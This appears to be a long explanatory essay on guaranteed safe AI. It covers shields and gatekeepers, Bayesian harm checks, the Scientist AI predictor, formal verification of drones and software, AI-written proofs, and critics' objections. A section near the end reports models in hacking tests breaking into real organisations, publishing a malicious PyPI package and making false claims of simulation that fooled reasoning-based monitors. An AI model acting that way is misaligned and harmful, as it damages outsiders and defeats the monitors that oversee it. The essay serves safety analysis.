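Shields can also reduce performance. Seo and colleagues' uncertainty-aware filter, a shield built on a learned model, roughly halved a simulated robot's failures but left 8 per cent of its tasks unfinished.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the designer can estimate a range for each from data and protect against the worst case. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a risk budget for its whole run. Suppose, with invented figures, that the budget is 1 per cent and that a robot can save time by taking shortcuts. Each shortcut leads to a slippery patch with a probability of at most 0.1, and from the patch even the best policy fails 5 per cent of the time. One shortcut therefore carries a risk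 of at most 0.5 per cent. Two carry at most 0.95 per cent, because the robot reaches the second shortcut only if it avoided the first patch. A third would raise the worst-case total to about 1.36 per cent, so the shield blocks it.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, their shield allows every policy that is safe in the worst case for a given set of probability ranges, and no others. The safety guarantee carries over to the real environment with the same confidence that the ranges contain the true probabilities. In their experiments, shields that used a single best estimate for each probability sometimes violated the safety limit.

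### Gatekeepers for more capable AI

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a DNA synthesis machine that would run an order only if it came with a valid proof of safety. This applies the same arrangement to an untrusted AI. The AI is the main controller, the proof checker is the monitor, and the backup is to do nothing.

David Dalrymple's original plan for the British programme, *Safeguarded AI: Constructing safety by design* (2024), called such a safeguard a *gatekeeper* and proposed using frontier AI to build it. One AI would help experts write the world model and the specification, which people would then audit. A second would search for proofs. A modified training process would adapt a powerful model until the second AI could prove a bound on the probability of harm from deploying it. A formally verified program would check the proof. Much of the work would therefore happen before deployment,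 whereas the DNA machine checks every order. The plan suggested starting with contained systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. The programme has since moved away from this plan.

### When nobody knows which world model is right

A gatekeeper's designers may have several world models that all fit the data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) call these models theories and treat one of them as correct, without knowing which. If the theories were put to a majority vote, a harmful action could be approved even though the correct theory predicts the harm. Rejecting every action that any credible theory rates as too dangerous would prevent this, as long as the correct theory still counts as credible.

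Each theory has a *posterior*, the probability that it is true given the data so far. The method ranks the theories from most to least probable and adds up their posteriors in that order. It keeps a theory if the theory's posterior is at least a fraction *α* of the running total, which includes the theory itself:

> keep theory *n* if *P*ₙ ≥ *α* × (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ)

It then refuses the action if any theory it has kept gives a probability of harm above a chosen limit. Suppose there are three theories about an action:

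| Theory | Posterior | Running total | Posterior ÷ running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.001 |
| second | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| third | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0566. The cautious maximum depends on the cut-off *α*:

| Method | Theories kept | Estimate of harm | With a limit of 0.03 | With a limit of 0.1 |
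|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, *α* above 1/3 | first | 0.001 | allow | allow |
| Maximum, *α* above 0.1 and up to 1/3 | first and second | 0.02 | allow | allow |
| Maximum, *α* of 0.1 or less | all three | 0.5 | refuse | refuse |
| Average | all three, weighted | 0.0566 | refuse | allow |

With a low cut-off, using the maximum blocks an action that using the average allows under the looser limit. With a higher cut-off, the maximum can be less cautious than the average, because it leaves out the third theory, which still has a weight of one tenth in the average.

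The paper's theorem specifies how low the cut-off *α* must be. Let *δ* be the accepted chance that the method fails, and let the *prior* of the true theory be its probability before any data arrived. If *α* is less than *δ* times this prior, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the maximum is at least the true probability of harm for every action at every time.

The proof uses the same idea as the certificate for the machine with faults. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/*δ* is at most *δ*. If it never grows that much, the true theory's posterior stays at or above *δ* times its prior, which is more than *α*. Since the running total can't exceed one, the method then never drops the true theory.

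Suppose all three theories in the example started with a prior of 1/3. For 95 per cent confidence, *α* must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The method then keeps all three theories and refuses the action under either limit. To drop the third theory, the engineer would need an *α* above 0.1, and the theorem would then guarantee less than 70 per cent confidence.

The theorem allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, including on the agent's actions. It assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that the list is finite or countably infinite, and that the computer calculates the posteriors exactly. The engineer also has to guess a lower limit for the true theory's prior to set *α*. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule eventually works. It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability,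 which is the third theory in the example. But the theorem for that rule doesn't establish how much data is enough.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever had ten features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, one of 1,024 possible lists, determined which features added to the payout. If a payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended. The agent preferred levers with high expected payouts, so it had a reason to take dangerous actions. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games with each check.

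The method refused almost every action when *α* was near zero, so the agent rarely died but earned little, and it rarely refused anything when *α* was near one, and the agent died often. In between, it did about as well as the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. Every list had the same prior, 1/1,024, so 95 per cent confidence requires an *α* below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when *α* is above about 0.001. At high values of *α*, the method still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for safe levers. It usually underestimated the risk for levers with a true harm probability of 0.5.

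Even a check that used the true theory allowed many deaths when the limit on the risk of death was 0.1 per action. If every action carries that risk, the chance of dying within 25 turns is about 93 per cent. The limit for each action therefore has to be much lower than the risk people would accept for the whole run.

Keeping several theories also offers some protection against an agent that tampers with the evidence. "Harm has occurred" and "the sensors have recorded harm" predict the same data while the sensors work, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. With a low enough *α*, the method is very likely to keep both. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the check can refuse the agent's first attempt to do so.

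### Whether the predictor itself can be trusted

Nobody can calculate exact posteriors over theories of the real world, so a large neural network would have to estimate them. A network capable enough to do this might have goals of its own and understate the risk of actions that serve them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a suitable training method makes this very unlikely. The paper calls its design *Scientist AI*.

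The design relies on two main choices. First, the training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The network then treats a human statement as evidence to explain rather than something to imitate, so it should not absorb the speaker's goals. Second, training targets the posterior given a fixed dataset and never rewards the network for what happens in the world after it gives an answer. Separate, auditable code determines what to do with the answers.

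That code includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if the answer is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by a set threshold or more. A threshold of 0.7 blocks any answer that would multiply the odds by about two or more. The limit is relative, so doubling odds of one in a billion counts as much as doubling odds of one in ten. Increases can also compound across answers, since ten answers that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would all pass the check but together multiply the odds by about 58.

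The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a *dangerous* predictor, one that raises the odds of the harm by more than a set amount over its whole deployment, even with the guardrail. The proof groups possible predictors into bands according to their training error. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let *C* be the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share in any band. Then:

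> probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If one random predictor in a million is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies this share by at most 100, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous is at most 1 in 10,000. As Bengio and colleagues note, the proof is a few lines of algebra, because a limit that holds in every band also holds for all the bands together. The main question is whether *C* and *R* are small.

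Bengio and colleagues argue for a small *R* on the grounds that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 healthy users. Suppose this harm requires the guardrail to approve 100 dangerous replies to each user, and that one predictor in 100 would make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

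But a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A single learned habit, such as treating flattery as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100 had that habit, *R* would be at least 0.01. The paper acknowledges a similar weakness, which is that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the training error.

A reason to expect a small *C* is that training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. However, the theorem assumes the limit on *C* and does not prove it. Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but a failed search would not prove the claim.

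The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior rather than by what would actually happen, so a predictor could count as safe and still cause harm if the data contain too little information to reveal a hazard. Bengio and colleagues therefore exclude honest mistakes due to limited data or computing power. They also exclude deliberate misuse, deliberately misleading data, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. They state what the process for labelling claims and facts must achieve, but don't supply one. LawZero, the non-profit organisation where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, describes the result as "not an absolute guarantee" in its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). It still considers the predictor an ideal monitor for other AI systems.

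Bengio and colleagues answer several objections, including that a system trained to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable. They reply that each training run uses fixed data, so steering the world can't improve the predictor's training score. What happens after deployment can enter only a later run, as ordinary evidence. This is the most convincing part of their case because it removes the most direct incentive to manipulate people.

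Another objection is that training might happen to produce a network that pursues a goal internally, even though nothing rewarded it for doing so. They answer that such a network would still have to make coordinated errors to cause serious harm, and that predictors that make such errors are rare. This reply is only as strong as the estimates of *C* and *R*.

A third objection is that the network may have learned more than its answers show. One component of the design proposes explanations in plain language, and the predictor must then assign a probability to each statement in them. Bengio and colleagues hope that this would expose a hidden agenda or make it harder to maintain, but they accept that the check could miss knowledge that the network can't express in words.

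Code around a system that only predicts can search, run experiments and use tools, so any goals are explicit and open to audit. This is the reply to critics who may say that such a system will lose out to agents that act. The theorem doesn't cover the safety of the combined system.

### What monitoring adds to a guarantee

In guaranteed safe AI, the guarantee holds only if the world model covers reality, and a monitor can test that condition. Monitoring is therefore useful even for a system with a guarantee, though some critics say a real guarantee would make it pointless. Dalrymple and colleagues propose comparing sensor readings with what the model allows, and switching to a trusted backup when the two disagree.

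Suppose the car's monitor measures a deceleration of only 4.2 m/s² during a full stop. The model assumes that braking always reaches 5 m/s², so the model is wrong and the 40-metre boundary no longer holds. The monitor can move the boundary to 48 metres or take the car out of service. The shield in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* similarly detects when the environment violates one of its assumptions, then revises the specification and rebuilds itself.

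A monitor can help prevent harm only if the error shows up early enough to act on. If the first sign of brake failure comes 40 metres from the wall, the warning is too late. The backup must also not depend on the assumption that failed. Full braking is a good response to a faulty network, but if the brakes are faulty, the car needs a second, independent system.

### Checks that refuse too much

A cautious check can make a system useless, as the gambling experiment showed. If the check has to keep even one theory in which the car's brakes always fail, it will never let the car move, much as allowing for total brake failure made the earlier guarantee vacuous. Bengio and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2024. They suggested that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would give the system evidence against overly pessimistic theories.

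More data can also help. As Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield collects observations, the ranges for the unknown probabilities shrink and the shield allows more actions. In their experiments, the agent's rewards recovered as the number of samples grew, while the shield kept to the safety limit throughout. This worked because the designers already knew which states to include, and more samples of the same kind don't help with a danger nobody has listed.

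A third remedy is a better backup. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, note that a Simplex system can give its main controller only as much freedom as the proof about its backup supports. If engineers can prove only that the car's brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², the backup must take over at 50 metres, even if the brakes always deliver 5. Jäger and colleagues give a mobile robot several backup controllers and calculate, while the robot runs, which one allows the main controller the most freedom. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when they introduced faults.

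The acceptable loss of performance depends on the alternatives. Dalrymple's plan for the British programme suggested that safeguarded systems might need to deliver only a little over 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. In its simplified model, that could be enough for rival developers to agree to use only such systems, provided the agreement lasted less than 15 years.

Refusing is also not always safe. The guardrail in the 2026 paper assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where not answering is risky need a separate analysis. Examples include someone asking a chatbot about their chest pain and an aircraft in flight, which needs a backup that can fly it.

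## How verified systems have fared in use

The best-documented test of verified software was a series of attacks on aircraft. In the 2010s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether formal methods could keep hackers out of vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how two of the vehicles fared: a small quadcopter with open-source software, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

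### Six weeks to break in

Before the researchers changed anything, a "Red Team" of professional attackers spent six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then control the quadcopter themselves.

The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved three properties of the new system. It never misuses memory, which rules out many common attacks. It discards every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. And every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motor controller, though an attacker can still jam the radio to stop messages from arriving. The Red Team had another six weeks, again with all the source code, and could not break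 in.

The second round was harder to defend. Real vehicles nearly always contain some unverified software, so the engineers added some. They ran it on seL4, the verified operating system core, which divided one of the quadcopter's computers into two partitions. One partition held the verified code, including all communication with the ground. The other ran Linux and a camera application, both unverified. The Red Team started inside the Linux partition with full administrator rights, so they could run any program there. In six weeks they did not get out of the partition or disturb the flight of either aircraft. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying.

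This result depended on what seL4's developers had proved. They proved that the kernel, which is about 10,000 lines of code, does what its formal specification requires and enforces the rules about which program may use which memory. Engineers can configure it so that partitions cannot interfere with one another. The developers also proved that the machine code has the same meaning as the source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The proof is about 480,000 lines long. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took eleven, and improving the tools took another nine.

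As with red-teaming of chatbots, a failed attack doesn't give a failure rate. The contrast with the first attack is better evidence, because the Red Team had the same time and access when they took over the original quadcopter. But some of the improvement must have come from checking credentials at all, since the original had no security and an ordinary rewrite could have added some. That explains the result with the two partitions less well, because the attackers there were already inside.

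In the last phase, the engineers added a verified run-time monitor that overrides all other software to keep the helicopter inside a set area. In a demonstration, the helicopter stayed inside that area both when a disloyal maintenance worker loaded malicious software and when a camera arrived with such software installed.

### Where the bugs turned up

Fisher and colleagues warn that results like these hold only if the assumptions do. Their example is CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. John Regehr, a programming language researcher, tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs in 2011. Some were in CompCert, in its model of the processor and in the part that first reads the program, which had no proof at the time. Regehr found no bugs in CompCert's middle part, which did have a proof, after six years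 of processor time, but he found bugs in that part of every other compiler he tested.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a search for bugs of every kind in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service can survive the loss of one. Such systems are hard to write because a message may get lost or arrive twice and a server may crash at any moment.

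The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, and noted the assumptions behind each system. They then ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered messages, interrupted disk writes and produced false error reports from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs known from unverified systems. The researchers found 16 bugs, and the developers confirmed or fixed nearly all of them.

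| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, disk and memory | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require a server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | a fault could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

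Most of the 11 bugs in the first row made servers crash or hang. Several came from simple misunderstandings about the network. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages, so a repeated old update could overwrite a newer one.

One bug involved code that the tools had generated from a verified program. When one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran out of stack memory while listing the requests the first had missed, and crashed. The proof did not cover the program's memory use.

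IronFleet's specification did not require the server to ignore repeated requests. This gap resembles the one in the specification that a program could satisfy by always returning an empty list. The server did ignore repeated requests, but Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the gap and had not set out to prove that property. Users may well have expected it, and without it, servers that handled payments could have charged some customers twice.

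The empty last row is the study's best evidence for verification. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months, looking specifically for errors in the protocols, the most intricate part of these systems, and found none. Mature unverified systems have many such errors. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, also had no bugs in its connecting code.

The study covered only three prototypes and left out bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware. Its finding that bugs gather where proved and unproved code meet is therefore partly a result of where the researchers looked. The finding is still useful because the connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically amount to a few hundred lines, which engineers can test thoroughly. The researchers built tests for these parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed the tests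 after finding the bugs, so the tests may miss more of any new ones.

### Memory that changes by itself

A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps whatever the program last wrote there. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that this is false for many ordinary memory chips. The cells in a chip lie in rows, and reading one row repeatedly can disturb the electric charge in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. Kim's team produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. In 2015 security researchers at Google used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to let an ordinary program take control of a computer running Linux.

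An attacker in the quadcopter's Linux partition who could flip a bit in the table where seL4 records which memory each partition may use might gain access to the verified partition, even if seL4 carried out every instruction correctly. HACMS did not test this; its researchers assumed correct hardware, and its rules excluded hardware attacks. It is unclear whether that exclusion covers Rowhammer, which exploits a hardware fault to flip bits but can be carried out with software alone.

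Alpha particles caused random errors in Intel's memory chips in 1978, but an attacker who uses Rowhammer can choose when bits flip and, to some extent, which ones. A chip's error rate in normal use therefore does not indicate the risk under attack. If the model allowed any bit to change at any time, the proof would guarantee nothing. The engineer needs memory that resists the attack, or at least a justified limit on how many bits can flip before the hardware corrects them.

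### Proofs written by AI

Fisher and colleagues advised engineers not to verify existing programs, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together than to work out afterwards what somebody else's code is supposed to do. They also cited a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. Both obstacles have since shrunk, because AI can now do much of the work.

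Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs use, for instance to open images. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

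The project began with existing tests, each of which called one part of a library with many different inputs and reported any crash. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), Claude rewrote such tests as formal specifications and then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the libraries, would not fail under stated conditions. The proofs cover the compiled code that the processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, but people still have to judge whether the specifications are right.

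The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which had escaped ordinary testing for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of working memory, a combination that random tests are unlikely to try. Another allowed a counter to fall below its minimum, which could make a decompression program write outside its allotted memory. The work also uncovered a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude repaired bugs that it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

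The proofs average about 750,000 lines per entry point, more than the whole proof of seL4. It would be impractical for people to write proofs this long, but producing these mainly takes computing power. Anthropic expects the amount needed to fall substantially as models improve and reuse earlier proofs.

Anthropic also stresses that verified software can still have bugs. Each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its own proof, so a function proved never to crash can still return a wrong answer. The programs ran one task at a time in a model of Linux, included all their library code in a single file and used RISC-V processor instructions. Most phones and laptops use other processors, and verifying the same library for them requires a new proof.

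In November 2026, Google DeepMind's engineers and AI agents proved that the encryption code of Signal, a messaging app, works correctly as compiled for Arm processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. About 1.2 million lines of proof cover the protocol's mathematics, and another 5.3 million connect that mathematics to individual processor instructions. The agents flagged one per cent of the code for human review.

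The agents first wrote the formal description of Arm instructions, memory and Linux on which the rest depends. This description is the project's world model, and an error in it could affect every proof built on it, even if a machine had checked each step. Regehr found some of CompCert's bugs in a model of the processor.

A running program can also differ from what was proved. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the system exists as a paper, a formally stated protocol and working code, and the team does not promise that the three agree. It includes two programs for checking the evidence, a slow one with a proof that it accepts only what the theorem covers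 and a fast one for daily use. The guarantee for the fast one again depends on testing, in which it always gave the same answer as the slow one.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is now funding more attempts of this kind. Its chief executive is Kathleen Fisher, the first author of the HACMS paper. The programme Ammann directs, which has turned towards cybersecurity, is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals asked for machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions and threat models (descriptions of what an attacker can do). Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with work in eight-week cycles. The projects have not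 yet reported results.

### The arithmetic of a wrong model

A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how quickly a small error in a model can weaken a guarantee, which none of these cases shows. The probability that a proved property holds in reality is at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps the proof covers and *ε* is the largest chance, at any step, that the real system departs from the model, given that it has matched the model so far.

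With an *ε* of 0.0001, the formula guarantees a probability of only 0.37 over 10,000 steps. A controller that acts ten times a second takes that many steps in less than 17 minutes.

| Steps | Guaranteed probability when *ε* is 0.0001 | Largest *ε* that guarantees 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | about 1 in a million |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | about 1 in 10 million |

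By the 3/*n* rule, the engineer would need about three million error-free test steps to support an *ε* of one in a million.

The formula allows errors at different steps to be dependent, but the limit *ε* must hold at every step, whatever has happened before, and not just on average. Suppose a model of a car is wrong on one step in 10,000 averaged over a year, but on one step in ten when the road is icy. After ten steps on ice, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.35. A planner may choose actions that lead to such conditions, as the delivery robot did with its shortcut, and an attacker will seek them out deliberately.

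The formula can also be far too pessimistic, because it counts every departure from the model as a failure. If only one error in 100 leads to harm, the chance of avoiding harm for 10,000 steps rises from 0.37 to 0.99. A monitor that catches 99 errors in 100 in time has the same effect. Nor does the formula suit a mistake that happens at most once. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a mechanic fitted the wrong brakes, which would show at the first step, and that the model is otherwise perfect. Then *ε* has to be 0.01, and the formula guarantees practically nothing after 10,000 steps, although the real chance of trouble is 1 per cent. In such a case it is better to add up the separate chances of a first error at each step:

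> probability that the property holds ≥ 1 − (*ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *ε*ₙ)

Here the first term is 0.01 and the others are zero, so the guarantee is 0.99.

A model may also be slightly wrong all the time, like the one that assumed the machine's new faults appeared with probability 0.3 when the true figure was 0.4. The formula would treat that difference as an *ε* of 0.1, and its guarantee would be below 1 per cent after 50 changes, even though the actual risk of an explosion was about 2 per cent. A model with a range of probabilities handles this kind of error better.

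### A simulation with a real internet connection

When a premise is false from the start, valid reasoning from it cannot guarantee the conclusion. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases from tests of Anthropic models' hacking skills. Each exercise asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret, and each prompt stated that the model had no internet access. If that had been true, no attack could have reached a real company.

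In all four cases a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it. Nobody had offered a formal proof that the tests were safe, but a proof would have failed in the same way. Even if it is true that a program on an isolated machine cannot harm outsiders, that theorem does not apply to a machine with a connection.

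The premise that everything was simulated was open to doubt during the tests. Anthropic first attributed the attacks to the models' belief in this premise, but later concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. It also tested new monitors on the records of the main incidents. Monitors that relied on the models' written reasoning missed the PyPI case because they accepted the model's false statement that its surroundings were simulated. Trying to reach an outside address before each exercise would have tested the premise directly.

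## Whether systems too complex to model exactly can be bounded

The hacking exercises depended on one false premise. A guarantee for a powerful general-purpose AI would depend on far more premises, including some about how diseases work and how people react to what they read. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI believe engineers can bound such a system even though nobody can model its surroundings exactly.

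### The case in four claims

The developers of an AI system that could cause a catastrophe should show a numerical limit on the risk before anyone uses it. A guarantee based on a world model and a specification can supply that limit, but testing alone can't. People can build good enough models and specifications in time.

Dalrymple and colleagues defend the demand for a number by comparing AI with aircraft, nuclear power stations and medical devices, which must all pass strict safety certification. Some AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better structural theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The example shows the value of models, although materials and inspection improved too. But bridge engineers rely on estimates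 with generous safety margins, not on proofs that the bridge will stand.

Critics mostly accept that dangerous systems need strong evidence of safety, but some doubt that a number is the best form of evidence. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he would rather see people list the threats that concern them and explain why each would or wouldn't be a problem. Such a list is easier to produce than a bound, but a regulator can't tell from it whether the total risk is one in a thousand or one in a million, so nobody can compare that risk with the level society accepts.

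The claim about testing is the best supported of the four. Any test record is limited, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that powerful AI will itself create situations that no earlier test contained. But this doesn't show that world models do better, since they also depend on observations, and allowing for things nobody has observed can make the guarantee vacuous. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether a model can support the guarantee and whether people can build one in time.

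### Proofs about symbols and facts about the world

A proof follows from rules, and critics object that nobody has a complete set of rules for complicated physical systems. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check the digital design of its landing navigation system. The check ruled out certain design errors but did not cover the atmosphere, the parachute or a faulty transistor. About half of all missions to Mars have failed. If software caused a fifth of those failures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent. The critics expect proofs about AI to be similarly limited, covering at best a rough approximation of the system's behaviour for a short time. They add that if it were practical to prove that a drone can't crash, somebody would already have done it, because the proof would be so valuable.

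This last point is somewhat weaker now that AI has made it much easier to prove things about software, but those proofs still don't cover the parachute.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that using a world model, specification and verifier doesn't remove the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit", and someone still has to convince him that the model matches the real world and that the verification is sound. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by another method.

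Replacing one safety question with another is progress if the new question is easier to answer. For example, it is easier for an inspector to check whether a lift's brake holds the car than to answer the vague question of whether the lift is safe. But determining whether a model includes every way people might respond to advice is no easier than determining whether the advice is safe.

The further claim is too strong unless "ensure" means "prove". Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and they had good evidence about its risks from the patients who took it. They had to assume that future patients would resemble past ones, but they didn't need a model of the body that could support a proof.

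### How much a bound needs to know

Critics also doubt that anyone could collect the data. Even with perfect laws of biology, nobody could predict what a virus would do to a person without a description of that person's body. In 2024, researchers at Google and Harvard published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map showed some 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and took up 1.4 petabytes.

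A bound can need far less data than an exact prediction. Suppose a weight of mass *m* hangs on a spring of stiffness *k*. If *x* is its distance from its resting point and *v* its speed, then without friction its energy *E* stays constant:

> *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

The first term can't be negative, so ½*kx*² is at most *E*, and *x* is at most √(2*E*/*k*). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of at most 1 joule, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting point. The engineer doesn't need to know where the weight started or simulate its motion, and the bound holds for ever. Friction only lowers the energy, so the bound still holds when there is friction.

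But if somebody pushes the weight, the energy rises and the bound fails. The method also depends on finding a quantity that stays constant or only falls, like the barrier certificates described earlier. For the spring, that quantity is energy, but nobody has found one that would bound what a new virus does to a body, or what a large neural network or a human mind will do next.

Part of the disagreement is over how strong the guarantee has to be. Critics assumed the aim was a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe, now science and technology lead of the British programme, replied that the aim is a limit on the probability of failure. The critics answered that a limit is of little use against a determined attacker. If each order to a DNA machine has a 1 per cent chance of producing a dangerous virus, someone who places 100 orders has a 63 per cent chance of getting one. This is a good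 reason to reject a limit of 1 per cent, but not to reject all limits. With a limit of one in a million, an attacker who places 100 orders has at most a one in 10,000 chance.

The critics also argued that a weak limit would take nearly as much modelling as a strong one. Whether it would depends on the source of the uncertainty. If the engineer doesn't know what a virus does to people, she has to model much of the biology to prove even a weak limit. If she is only unsure about random faults in the machine that screens the orders, her proof can cover every order an attacker might place, and she needs probabilities only for the faults.

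The designer of a system may also be its attacker. Defenders of the approach note that bridge builders make bridges that stay safe by following design rules, and propose that an AI should prove that its designs follow the rules too. But engineers wrote those rules for people who want the bridge to stand. An AI that wanted it to fall might follow every rule and exploit something the rules don't cover. The defenders agree that current rules are too weak to prevent this, and want proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of attackers.

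Such proofs are feasible for a program's own behaviour, as the verified quadcopter showed. Proving that a program harms nothing else is much harder. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the verifier would need a model of that database and of every other system the program can reach.

### A machine that makes DNA

A DNA synthesiser makes DNA from a given sequence of letters. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two guarantees for such machines, one much broader than the other, and the two sides of the debate have often argued about different guarantees.

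Under the broad guarantee, the machine rejects any sequence that could help someone produce a pathogen, a toxic chemical or another substance harmful to health. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and an AI verifies that each sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise wrote that AI for biochemical design would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans.

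Hatfield-Dodds says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. AI may shorten the wait, but current simulations are far from modelling a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterial cell with a minimal set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a disease can take years to run its course.

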